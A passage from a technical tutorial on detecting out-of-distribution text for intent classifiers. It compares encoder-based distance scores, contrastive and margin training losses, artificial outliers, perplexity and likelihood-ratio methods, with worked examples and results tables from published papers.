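| Tweets, toxic or not | Wikipedia comments | 44.4% | 88.5% | 53.4% |
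| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | Tweets | 73.7% | 96.3% | 85.9% |
| News Category, 5 classes | Other classes | 90.1% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| AGNews, 4 classes | Other classes | 87.6% | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| ROSTD | Its OOD requests | 31.3% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| CLINC150 | Its out-of-scope queries | 73.3% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

The combination averaged 36.5%, against 50.3% for the untouched encoder and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. It beat both only on AGNews, so its better average comes mainly from avoiding their worst failures. "Near perfect" also overstates the untouched encoder's performance, since in the tests on toxic language it accepted 44% of the Wikipedia comments and 74% of the tweets, even though both came from a different source than the training data.

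Averaging weakens a signal that appears in only one encoder. Suppose the balance question scores 4 standard deviations above the mean in the fine-tuned encoder and at the mean in the untouched one. The average is 2. If the two scores vary independently on ID texts, their average has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the question is only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. This is a reason not to add the untouched encoder when all the expected foreign texts are near-OOD.

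The second encoder roughly doubles the computation, but Chen and colleagues found that using the same amount of computation for a second fine-tuned model helped far less. That ensemble's average FPR95 was 56.1%, barely better than one fine-tuned model alone. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, also combine an original and a fine-tuned model, but they use the ratio of the likelihoods the two models assign to a text.

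### When the classifier could still label the text

The most striking win for the encoder without fine-tuning is in detecting SST-2 snippets as out-of-distribution against IMDB reviews, but this pair tests background shift, so the sentiment labels still apply. At the threshold that accepts 95% of IMDB reviews, Uppaal and colleagues' encoder would flag 996 of every 1,000 SST-2 snippets. A classifier as accurate on SST-2 as Hendrycks and colleagues' IMDB-trained BERT (87.6%) would have labeled about 870 of those 996 correctly.

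Chen and colleagues defend rejecting background-shifted texts because accuracy tends to drop on them and mistakes can be harmful in safety-critical systems. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting all OOD text is more conservative than selective prediction, in which a model answers whenever it is likely to be right.

The choice depends on how bad a wrong label is compared with a referral to a person. With an error rate of 12.4%, rejecting every snippet is better than accepting every snippet only if a wrong label is more than about eight times as bad as a referral (1/0.124 ≈ 8.1). That might hold for medical notes, but it seems unlikely for film reviews. For the bank, a detector that rejects "yo can u shift 100 to savings" because of its style would mostly annoy customers. The encoder without fine-tuning may still be useful there to alert staff, since a sudden rise in its scores would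 suggest that messages are arriving from a new source.

### Choosing by the expected shift

1. Decide whether valid texts in a new style should be rejected. If not, leave the untouched encoder out of the rejection rule, and use the classifier's confidence to withhold doubtful answers.
2. If the main risk is unseen classes from the same domain, as it is for the bank, fine-tune until ID validation accuracy levels off. Compute both the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores from the fine-tuned encoder and compare them on held-out classes.
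3. If the main risk is text from other domains, and rejecting it is right, take the score from an untouched copy of the encoder and the label from a fine-tuned one.
4. If both kinds are likely, or nobody knows what will arrive, average the two normalised scores. Check how many valid requests in unfamiliar styles the combination rejects.
5. If there is time for only one encoder run per text and other domains are a concern, use the fine-tuned encoder from the earliest epoch with acceptable accuracy.
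6. If there are no labels yet, start with the untouched encoder and a nearest-neighbour or one-mean Mahalanobis score, and expect it to miss most near-OOD requests.

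## Contrastive and margin-based training objectives

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for fine-tuning, depends only on the probability the model gives the correct class, so texts of the same class can lie far apart in the embedding space as long as the classification layer can tell them from other classes. Contrastive and margin-based objectives also train the encoder to place texts of the same class close together and texts of different classes far apart. If the bank's transfer requests and fraud reports form two tight clusters with a wide gap between them, there is more empty space where a distance score can detect a text that belongs to neither.

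Training on ID texts alone can't guarantee that an OOD text falls in the gap between clusters, because the encoder's features may place it inside one. The Mahalanobis score divides by the variance, so tighter clusters improve it only if their spread shrinks proportionally more than their distance from OOD texts does.

### A margin between cosines

Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, took the large-margin cosine loss from face recognition and applied it to intents. Write $\cos\theta_j$ for the cosine between a text's embedding and the weight vector of class $j$. For a text of class $y$, the loss is

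$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LMC}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Cosines don't depend on vector length, so the network can't lower the loss by making embeddings longer. The factor $s$ widens the range of the logits. Without it, two logits could differ by at most 2, and the top probability in a two-class problem could never exceed about 88%. The margin $m$ lowers the correct class's logit during training. Lin and Xu used $s = 30$ and $m = 0.35$.

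Suppose a transfer request has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the transfer class and 0.4 with the bill class. Without the margin, the logits are 18 and 12, and the transfer class gets a probability of 99.8%, leaving training almost nothing to correct. With the margin, the transfer logit drops to 7.5, its probability falls to 1.1%, and the loss rises to 4.5. Training therefore keeps moving the request towards its own class until the two cosines differ by clearly more than 0.35.

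Lin and Xu trained a bidirectional LSTM, without transformer pretraining, and detected unknown intents with the local outlier factor. They report F1 averaged over ten runs on datasets that include ATIS, a set of requests about flights.

| Share of intents known | SNIPS, softmax loss | SNIPS, margin loss | ATIS, softmax loss | ATIS, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 67.3% | 69.6% |
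| 50% | 69.4% | 84.1% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| 75% | 65.8% | 78.8% | 38.9% | 39.6% |

The margin helped much more on SNIPS, whose intents come from different domains, than on ATIS, whose intents all concern flights. Lin and Xu attribute the low scores on ATIS to the overlap in meaning between known and unknown flight requests. The choice of metric probably contributes to the drop when 75% of the classes are known. Their sampling favoured frequent classes as the known ones, which left few unknown requests in the test set, and precision falls when the class to detect is rare.

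### Pulling and pushing pairs of texts

The cosine loss compares each text with one weight vector per class. The supervised contrastive loss compares texts with each other. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of text $i$ scaled to length 1, and let $P(i)$ be the other texts in the batch with the same label. The loss for text $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i^\top z_a/\tau}}$$

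The numerator pulls text $i$ towards texts of its own class, while the denominator pushes it away from all other texts in the batch, most strongly from those already close to it. A lower temperature $\tau$ concentrates the push on the closest texts.

The push fades quickly. Suppose $\tau = 0.3$ and the batch contains one text of the same class at cosine 1 and one of another class. The strength of the push is proportional to the other text's share of the denominator, which is 16% at a cosine of 0.5, 3.4% at 0 and 0.1% at −1. Zhou and colleagues argue that this stops too early for OOD detection, and they propose a loss based on squared distances between unscaled embeddings:

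$$\text{pull} = \sum_i \operatorname*{mean}_{p \in P(i)} \lVert h_i - h_p \rVert^2, \qquad \text{push} = \sum_i \operatorname*{mean}_{n \in N(i)} \max\left(0,\; \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n \rVert^2\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \frac{\text{pull} + \text{push}}{dM}$$

Here $M$ is the number of texts in the batch, $d$ the number of dimensions, and $N(i)$ the texts with a different label from text $i$. The pull term penalises any distance within a class. The push term penalises two texts of different classes only if their squared distance is below the margin $\xi$. Without OOD data, a developer has no good way to tune that margin, so Zhou and colleagues set it to the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class in the batch.

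For example, a batch might have two texts of class A, at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and two of class B, at (2, 0) and (2, 2). The squared distance is 1 within class A and 4 within class B, so the margin is 4. Each text has one other text in its class, so the pull term is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. Across the classes, only (1, 0) and (2, 0) are closer than the margin, with a squared distance of 1 and a shortfall of 3. For each of these two texts, the shortfall is averaged with a zero for the other text of the opposite class, which gives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The loss is (10 + 3) / (2 × 4) = 1.625.

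If the text at (2, 2) moves to (2, 1), the squared distance within class B and the margin both fall to 1. The pull term drops to 4, the push term to 0, and the loss to 0.5. The push term no longer separates the classes, even though their nearest texts are only as far apart as two texts of the same class.

Because the margin adapts to the embeddings, shrinking all four embeddings tenfold divides the loss by 100 without separating the classes any better, and the loss would be zero if every text had the same embedding. The cross-entropy loss has to prevent this collapse, so Zhou and colleagues minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}$. They set $\lambda = 2$ for RoBERTa, using only ID validation data to choose the value.

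### Results against other datasets

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa Large on each of their four ID datasets for ten epochs, in batches of 32, and tested it against datasets for other tasks. They compared three training setups and four scores, with five random seeds each. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the four ID datasets, with AUROC in brackets.

| Score | Cross-entropy only | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
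|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 35.0% (94.1%) | 46.3% (90.4%) | 33.7% (93.0%) |
| Energy | 34.7% (94.0%) | 43.5% (90.5%) | 31.0% (93.9%) |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% (98.5%) | 10.5% (98.3%) | 1.7% (99.5%) |
| Cosine | 9.7% (98.2%) | 13.0% (97.7%) | 3.8% (99.0%) |

Changing the score reduced the FPR95 more than changing the loss did. Switching from MSP to Mahalanobis distance cut it by almost 28 points without retraining, and the margin loss then cut it by another 5.6. The margin loss made little difference when the score was MSP, so a bank that can see only a classifier's probabilities would gain little from it.

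The supervised contrastive loss made the average worse with every score. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the distance measure was responsible by computing their margin loss with cosine distance. The Mahalanobis FPR95 was 3.0%, far lower than with the supervised contrastive loss, so the cutoff at a margin seems to matter more than the choice of distance.

About 80% of the improvement in the Mahalanobis average came from one dataset. With SST-2 as ID data, the FPR95 fell from 18.3% to 0.6%. On IMDB and TREC-10 it was already below 3%, and on 20 Newsgroups it fell only from 7.3% to 6.0%. But the gain held across encoders, with FPR95 falling from 9.3% to 2.0% for RoBERTa Base and from 21.5% to 8.1% for BERT Base.

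With either loss, accuracy on the four classification tasks stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the loss therefore doesn't make the bank's classifier meaningfully less accurate on supported requests, but it does require a training run.

### One class held out

These tests all used OOD texts from other tasks. Zhou and colleagues also held out one random class from TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups, trained on the remaining classes, and averaged the results of five trials.

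| Training and score | TREC-10 AUROC | TREC-10 FPR95 | 20 Newsgroups AUROC | 20 Newsgroups FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 73.7% | 56.5% | 76.4% | 80.7% |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 75.5% | 56.1% | 77.2% | 74.1% |
| Margin loss, MSP | 64.1% | 66.4% | 74.6% | 82.0% |
| Margin loss, Mahalanobis | 76.6% | 61.3% | 78.5% | 72.7% |

None of the AUROCs reached 80%. With the Mahalanobis score, the margin loss added about one point of AUROC, which could easily be chance with five randomly chosen classes, and on TREC-10 it worsened the FPR95.

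The pull term may explain this. To bring all transfer requests together, the encoder has to discard whatever distinguishes one from another. Some of that information may also distinguish a balance question from a transfer request. If so, the balance question moves into the transfer cluster, and the gap between transfers and fraud reports doesn't help detect it.

### A rerun with a very different FPR95

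Uppaal and colleagues reran Zhou and colleagues' objective on 20 Newsgroups, and their results depend heavily on the detection score used. The table compares the FPR95 reported in the two papers. The last column is for Uppaal and colleagues' model trained with cross-entropy alone.

| OOD data | Original, Mahalanobis | Original, cosine | Rerun, Mahalanobis | Rerun, nearest neighbour | Cross-entropy, nearest neighbour |
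|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 71.3% | 15.5% |
| Multi30K captions | 6.9% | 8.7% | 0.5% | 85.1% | 26.4% |
| IMDB | 4.7% | 7.4% | 14.4% | 26.1% | 29.2% |
| MNLI | 9.6% | 16.7% | 22.4% | 71.8% | 26.3% |
| RTE | 11.1% | 24.2% | 31.2% | 59.4% | 41.0% |
| News Category | – | – | 38.3% | 76.5% | 33.9% |
| CLINC150 out-of-scope | – | – | 0.5% | 38.8% | 24.7% |

On SST-2, the same objective gives an FPR95 of 1.5% with one score and 71.3% with the nearest-neighbour score. The nearest-neighbour formula can't fully explain this gap. Uppaal and colleagues normalise the embeddings and found that a single neighbour worked best, so their score ranks examples the same way as Zhou and colleagues' cosine score, which had an FPR95 of only 2.6% in the original paper.

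The AUROCs in the rerun are much closer, at 97.8% for Mahalanobis and 93.5% for nearest neighbours. A small group of odd newsgroup posts can produce this pattern. Suppose 4% of the ID posts look more foreign than every OOD text, and the rest look less foreign than any OOD text. The AUROC is then 96%, and the FPR95 is 0% because a threshold can accept 95% of the ID posts without accepting any OOD text. If the group grows to 6%, the AUROC falls only to 94%, but the FPR95 rises to 100% because the threshold must now accept some of the odd posts and therefore every OOD text.

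The SST-2 figures fit this account. With the nearest-neighbour score, the 5% of newsgroup posts rated most out-of-distribution rank above at least 71.3% of the SST-2 snippets. These misordered pairs make up 0.05 × 71.3 = 3.6 of the 6.5 points by which the AUROC falls short of 100%. The two scores may therefore differ mainly on a few percent of the newsgroup posts.

When an objective compresses each class into a tight cluster, a post that the classifier can't place may end up between clusters, where OOD text is supposed to fall. Uppaal and colleagues probably had more such posts than Zhou and colleagues, since their cross-entropy classifier labelled 86% of the test posts correctly, compared with 94% for Zhou and colleagues' classifier. Zhou and colleagues split the dataset at random, while the sizes of Uppaal and colleagues' split match the standard split by date, in which the test posts are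 later than the training posts.

Batch size may also contribute. Uppaal and colleagues don't describe the setup of the rerun, but their other runs used RoBERTa Base and batches of four. With 20 equally common classes, only about 27% of such batches contain two posts of the same class. In the rest, the loss has no same-class pair to pull together and no distance from which to set the margin, whereas a batch of 32 always contains at least one pair. However, if the loss had almost no effect, results should be close to those of cross-entropy, which had an FPR95 of 15.5% with nearest neighbours. The embedding layer is another possible cause, since Zhou and colleagues apply the loss after the last dense layer and Uppaal and colleagues usually take embeddings from before it.

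A developer who tries the margin loss should compute both kinds of distance score and read the ID texts that the scores rank as most likely to be OOD. For a classifier with many borderline texts, the false alarm rate and AUROC are useful checks on a surprising FPR95.

### Contrastive losses for intents

On intents, the supervised contrastive loss has a better record. Zeng, He and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained a classifier on CLINC150 with this loss first and then with cross-entropy. They also created a slightly altered copy of each text by moving its input vectors a small distance in the direction that most increases the classification loss:

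$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$$

The copy serves as an additional text of the same class that is difficult to pull closer to the others. Detection improved most when $\epsilon$ was between 1 and 2.

With BERT and a score that models each class as a Gaussian, contrastive training raised the F1 for out-of-scope queries from 66.2% to 68.0%. It helped more when training data was scarce. With an LSTM, F1 rose from 61.1% to 64.4% on half the training data and from 42.2% to 50.1% on a tenth. This may explain why Zeng and colleagues' result differs from that of Zhou and colleagues, whose datasets all had hundreds or thousands of texts per class.

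Both losses pull all texts of a class together, which can erase useful distinctions in a class with subgroups, such as the bank's transfer intent. Nearest-neighbour contrastive learning restricts $P(i)$ to the closest texts of the same class, so that distant subgroups can stay apart. Mou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Watch the Neighbors*, use such a loss to keep variety within classes and reduce overfitting to the known intents. They aim to group unsupported requests into new intents, so the encoder needs to keep differences that the current labels do not capture.

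Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, compared these losses using RoBERTa Base, averaging five runs. They also tested another nearest-neighbour contrastive method from 2022 and their own method, which trains on artificial outliers. The table gives AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets. The nearest-neighbour method uses the local outlier factor as its score, and the others use Mahalanobis distance.

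| Training | CLINC150 | CLINC150, half the training data | News Category, held-out classes | SST-2 against Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 97.6% (12.7%) | 96.8% (17.6%) | 79.8% (68.7%) | 64.6% (93.5%) |
| Supervised contrastive | 97.4% (13.9%) | 97.1% (13.2%) | 80.9% (67.8%) | 75.4% (82.5%) |
| Margin loss | 97.6% (11.2%) | 97.4% (13.9%) | 80.2% (66.2%) | 90.2% (60.2%) |
| Nearest-neighbour contrastive | 96.4% (19.8%) | 96.0% (23.9%) | 75.2% (78.5%) | 74.2% (90.8%) |
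| Artificial outliers | 97.7% (12.3%) | 97.5% (12.1%) | 81.8% (65.5%) | 92.8% (36.8%) |

With 100 training queries per intent, no objective improved much on cross-entropy. With 50, the supervised contrastive loss cut the FPR95 by 4.4 points, which agrees with Zeng and colleagues' finding about scarce data. The nearest-neighbour method did worst on three of the four tests, but both its training and its score differ from the other methods', so the table can't separate their effects.

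The only large gain is on SST-2 against Yelp, a background shift where rejecting more reviews mostly discards correct answers. For the bank, these results suggest that a contrastive or margin loss is worth adding when some intents have few examples, but will probably help little otherwise.

### Learned boundaries around each class

A single threshold treats all classes alike, although requests to pay a bill may vary much more than fraud reports. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, give each known class its own boundary. After ordinary training, their method (ADB) places a ball around each class centre $c_k$ and learns the radius $\Delta_k$ from the labelled ID texts. The classifier accepts a text as class $k$ only if

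$$\lVert h - c_k \rVert \leq \Delta_k$$

A loss increases a ball's radius when ID texts fall outside it, because the classifier would reject them, and decreases the radius when ID texts fall inside, because unused space in the ball could let in OOD texts. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022) explains that the radius settles where the two effects balance. If every text had an equally strong effect, the radius would settle at the median distance from the ball's centre and exclude half the class. The procedure needs no OOD texts, but a developer should check how many held-out ID texts the finished balls exclude.

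ADB assumes that a class extends about equally far in every direction. In the earlier Mahalanobis example, transfer requests had a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along the other. With a ball of radius 4, ADB accepts requests two standard deviations out along the first axis, but it also accepts the text at (0, 2), which is four standard deviations out along the second.

### Training on artificial outliers

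The objectives described so far do not control where OOD texts fall in the embedding space. Another group of methods trains on stand-ins for these texts. In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) make some outliers from the embeddings of ID texts and take others from open-domain datasets. They then train a classifier that recognises outliers directly, without a separate threshold.

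A simple way to make an outlier is to average the embeddings of two texts from different classes. If transfers centre on (0, 0) and bill payments on (6, 0), the average is (3, 0), where the earlier example placed the balance question. Such outliers are useful if unsupported requests fall between known classes. Using open-domain sentences as outliers instead assumes that OOD texts resemble general prose, so it mostly prepares the detector for far-OOD text. Doing without a threshold saves a step but removes the bank's easiest way to trade false alarms against missed requests.

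Jang and Lukasiewicz, in *NoiER*, make outliers by deleting, shuffling or replacing words in ID texts. They train the classifier to give these damaged texts a uniform distribution over the classes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \alpha\, \text{JSD}\left(p(\tilde x),\, u\right)$$

The second term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the prediction for the damaged text $\tilde x$ is from the uniform distribution $u$. The table gives AUROCs for DistilBERT with MSP, averaged over ten runs.

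| Kind of damage | AG's News headlines as ID, tweets as OOD | Tweets as ID, headlines as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 41.6% |
| Deletion | 64.6% | 95.0% |
| Shuffling | 76.3% | 78.8% |
| Replacement | 93.6% | 70.6% |
| All three | 87.6% | 92.4% |

Deletion was the best choice for one pair and worse than using no outliers for the other. Text length probably explains much of this reversal. The tweets average 42 tokens and the AG's News headlines about 10, so deleting words brings a tweet closer to a headline's length but makes a headline even less like a tweet. A developer who doesn't know what OOD texts will look like can't tell which kind of damage will work best, so using all three is safer.

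Kim and colleagues try to create outliers just outside the ID data. They mask the words of a training text one at a time, starting with those that receive the most attention from the start marker, until the text's Mahalanobis distance exceeds that of every training text in its class. During training, they replace the masked words with random ones and treat the outliers as an additional class in the margin loss, but not in the classification layer.

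For CLINC150 with half the training data, the outliers had an average distance of about 18,900, compared with 3,000 for ID test queries and at least 33,000 for texts from other datasets. Masking more words than necessary moved the outliers farther away and made detection worse. The random words raised the AUROC from 96.3% to 97.5%.

The benefits of the outliers and the margin loss seem to overlap. On SST-2 against Yelp, adding outliers raised the AUROC from 75.4% to 92.5% with the supervised contrastive loss, but only from 90.2% to 92.8% with the margin loss.

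Using masked ID texts as outliers relies on the assumption that an OOD text looks like an ID text without the words that identify its class. Masking might turn "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" into "___ 100 dollars from my ___ to my ___". But a customer might ask "how much is in my savings?", which contains a word typical of transfer requests but doesn't request a transfer. Masked outliers do little to train the detector on such questions.

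The bank could instead ask a language model to write plausible banking requests that match none of its intents. These would be closer to the balance question than masked text is, but they would cover only the kinds of request the model produces. Some would also turn out to be supported, as did some of the out-of-scope queries that crowd workers wrote for CLINC150, so people should check the labels. The test set should come from real customers or human writers, because a detector trained on one model's requests may do well on more of them but miss the unsupported requests that customers actually make.

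## Scoring a text by its likelihood under a language model

Training on artificial outliers requires guessing what OOD texts look like. A language model fitted to ID texts seems to avoid this guess, because it assigns a probability to any text and should assign low probabilities to OOD texts.

A decoder-only model gives a probability to each token in light of the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of a text $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is the sum of their logarithms:

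$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Perplexity averages this over the tokens and reverses the sign and the logarithm:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \log p(x)\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "pay my bill" the probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Their product is 0.008, so the log-likelihood is −4.8 and the perplexity is 5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens.

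Either $-\log p(x)$ or the perplexity can serve as an OOD score. These scores don't require class labels, and they depend on everything in the text, including features that a classifier ignores.

### How a foreign text can be more probable

The most obvious problem with raw log-likelihood is that it falls as a text gets longer, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. An out-of-distribution text of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.01 each has a log-likelihood of −46. An in-distribution text of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has −461, so it wrongly appears much further from the training distribution. Perplexity, which adjusts for length, ranks the two correctly, at 100 and 10. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues found this problem with a model trained on IMDB's long reviews. Raw log-likelihood had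 an AUROC near zero for detecting short SST-2 snippets, while perplexity reached 96.9%.

Perplexity still reflects how common the words are and how smoothly they follow one another. "Thank you very much for all your help" is highly predictable, although it is not a request for any of the bank's three actions. A genuine transfer request contains a name and an amount that no model can predict, so its perplexity may well be higher. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in the related task of detecting whether a text was in a model's pretraining data. A model may predict a text well because it was trained on it, or because the text consists of common phrases and familiar structures.

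A standard identity shows when foreign texts will come out as more probable on average. If they follow a distribution $q$ and the model is $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\log p(x)\right] = H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the foreign texts would be even under a perfect model of them. The divergence $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is the extra surprise from using $p$ instead of that perfect model. A mismatch between $p$ and the foreign texts raises only the divergence, and a low entropy can outweigh that increase.

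Generative models of images can find foreign data much more probable than data like their own training set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits, and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. A model trained on pictures of clothing also found handwritten digits more probable than clothing, at 1.83 bits against 2.96. The effect appeared in two other kinds of generative model, one of which predicts pixels one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens. However, a model trained on house numbers did not find CIFAR-10 more probable. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*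 (2021) notes that the failure is most common when the foreign data is "simpler" than the training data, as the identity would suggest.

A sequence can also be probable without being typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a log-likelihood of −10.5, yet that result would be very suspicious. Each sequence with 90 heads has a log-likelihood of only −32.5, but there are so many of them that almost every run has roughly 90 heads.

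*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether an input's likelihood is close to what ID data usually gets, and treats unusually high values as suspicious too. This detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases. For text, a developer could score each text by the distance between its log-perplexity and the average for held-out ID texts. The test can't detect a foreign text whose likelihood is typical of ID texts.

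### Perplexity and classifier confidence by type of shift

Arora and colleagues compared perplexity with MSP on 14 pairs of datasets. For perplexity, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a decoder-only model, to predict the next token of the ID texts. For MSP, they fine-tuned RoBERTa Base, which is about the same size, to predict the labels. The table gives AUROCs for ten of the pairs.

| ID data | Foreign data | Main shift | Perplexity | MSP |
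|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Category, 5 classes | Other 36 classes | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | Other 10 classes | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | Background | 97.9% | 66.2% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| IMDB | Yelp | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | Background | 98.9% | 85.9% |
| SNLI | RTE | Background | 94.6% | 78.7% |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 96.7% | 75.6% |
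| RTE | SNLI | Background | 81.2% | 45.1% |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 68.0% | 76.5% |

MSP detected out-of-distribution texts better than perplexity on both semantic shifts, and perplexity did better on all of the 12 background shifts except MNLI against RTE. Two dataset pairs are little evidence about semantic shift, and which method did better on DBPedia depends on the measure. At a threshold that catches 95% of the out-of-distribution DBPedia texts, perplexity also rejected 78.3% of the in-distribution texts, which is far too many but fewer than MSP rejected.

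Two further experiments by Arora and colleagues strengthen the evidence for this pattern. In the first, they appended Wikipedia text to some SST-2 snippets and online comments to others, and treated the snippets with comments as out-of-distribution. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the added passages grew from 25 to 200 words. In the second, MSP improved as they moved more news classes from the in-distribution set to the out-of-distribution set.

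The same paper also includes a simulation with two Gaussian classes, where the true density and the true class probabilities can be computed. The true density was still worse than the class probabilities at detecting semantic shift, so GPT-2 can't be the only cause of the weakness. In that test, 160 of the 200 dimensions carried no information about the class, and their ordinary variation obscured the change in the other 40.

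MNLI contains text from several genres, including fiction, travel writing and telephone conversations. In 20 tests with one genre as ID and another as foreign, perplexity had AUROCs of 60.6% to 92.7%, while MSP stayed close to chance, at 45.3% to 59.2%. But the classifiers still labelled 80.6% to 87.8% of the foreign texts correctly. Perplexity would suit the bank poorly because it would tend to flag a valid transfer request in unusual slang and miss the balance question.

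Repetition is a separate weakness, because a language model assigns a higher probability to a phrase that has just appeared. Arora and colleagues tested this with altered sentence pairs from MNLI. In one set, the phrase "and true is true" appears five times at the end of the first sentence. Perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6% on these examples, which means it usually ranked them as more familiar than real ones. In another set, the second sentence repeats the first with one word changed to its opposite, and the AUROC was 4.5%. MSP was little better than chance on both, at 51.6% and 55.3%. Text could therefore score as very familiar if a customer pastes the same irrelevant sentence several times, or if someone repeats text deliberately to evade the detector. A typicality test might catch such cases because their likelihood is unusually high.

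### Comparing with a background model

The background that hides a semantic shift would matter less if it could be subtracted. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with a second model, which learns the general statistics of the data but not the patterns specific to it. Suppose a text consists of a background part $x_B$, such as common words, and a semantic part $x_S$, and that the two are independent. Write $p$ for the model trained on ID data and $p_0$ for the background model. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

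$$\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \log \frac{p(x_B)}{p_0(x_B)} + \log \frac{p(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}$$

If both models predict the background equally well, the first term is about zero and only the semantic part remains. The OOD score is the negative of the log ratio:

$$d_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_0(x) - \log p(x)$$

For example, a model tuned on the bank's messages might assign a log-likelihood of −40 to a transfer request and −30 to a fluent text from another source.

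| Text | Tuned model | Background model | Log ratio | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer request | −40 | −60 | +20 | −20 |
| Fluent foreign text | −30 | −29 | −1 | 1 |

The tuned model alone ranks the transfer request as more foreign. But tuning made that request $e^{20}$ (almost 500 million) times as probable, while it made the foreign text slightly less probable, so the ratio of the probabilities after and before tuning ranks the two correctly. The relative Mahalanobis distance similarly subtracts one distance from another, using Gaussians fitted to embeddings.

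Zhang and colleagues use the Neyman-Pearson lemma to justify their likelihood ratio between an original and a fine-tuned model. If $p$ and $p_0$ were the true distributions of ID and foreign texts, no score could catch more foreign texts at the same false alarm rate than the ratio of the two. A background model is thus a guess about the distribution of foreign texts. Scoring by likelihood alone also amounts to assuming a distribution, one in which every string of a given length is equally probable and most foreign texts are therefore gibberish.

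Ren and colleagues trained the background model on the same data after randomly replacing some of the pixels or letters, usually 10% to 20%. This noise destroys specific patterns but leaves general statistics mostly intact. With clothing images as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data, the AUROC rose from 8.9% with plain likelihood to 99.4% with the ratio. Digits had received high likelihoods because they contain many black pixels, and the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood.

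The gain was smaller on sequences of bacterial DNA, which resemble text more closely. The AUROC for unknown classes of bacteria rose from 62.6% to 75.5%, compared with 63.4% for MSP. The confounding statistic in the DNA sequences was the share of the letters G and C. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of noise using other out-of-distribution data. A developer may not have such data, but they report that artificial out-of-distribution data can be used instead.

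### Noise-trained background models for intents

Gangal and colleagues applied the likelihood ratio to intent classification, using LSTM language models. They trained the background model on text in which each word had a 50% chance of being replaced. They drew the replacements from the vocabulary either uniformly or in proportion to word frequency or its square root.

They also tried a generative classifier, which is a language model that receives a class label as an additional input. It gives the probability $p(x \mid y)$ of a text under each class, and the likelihood of the text is a weighted sum over the classes:

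$$p(x) = \sum_{y} p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

This lets a likelihood score use the labels. The table gives AUROC, with the false alarm rate at 95% detection in brackets. In the SNIPS column, the known intents cover at least 75% of the training examples.

| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, from an LSTM classifier | 70.8% (100.0%) | 93.5% (16.7%) |
| Plain likelihood | 95.4% (18.9%) | 81.7% (54.6%) |
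| Ratio, uniform noise | 94.7% (36.7%) | 90.0% (44.6%) |
| Ratio, frequency noise | 93.6% (42.2%) | 94.0% (27.0%) |
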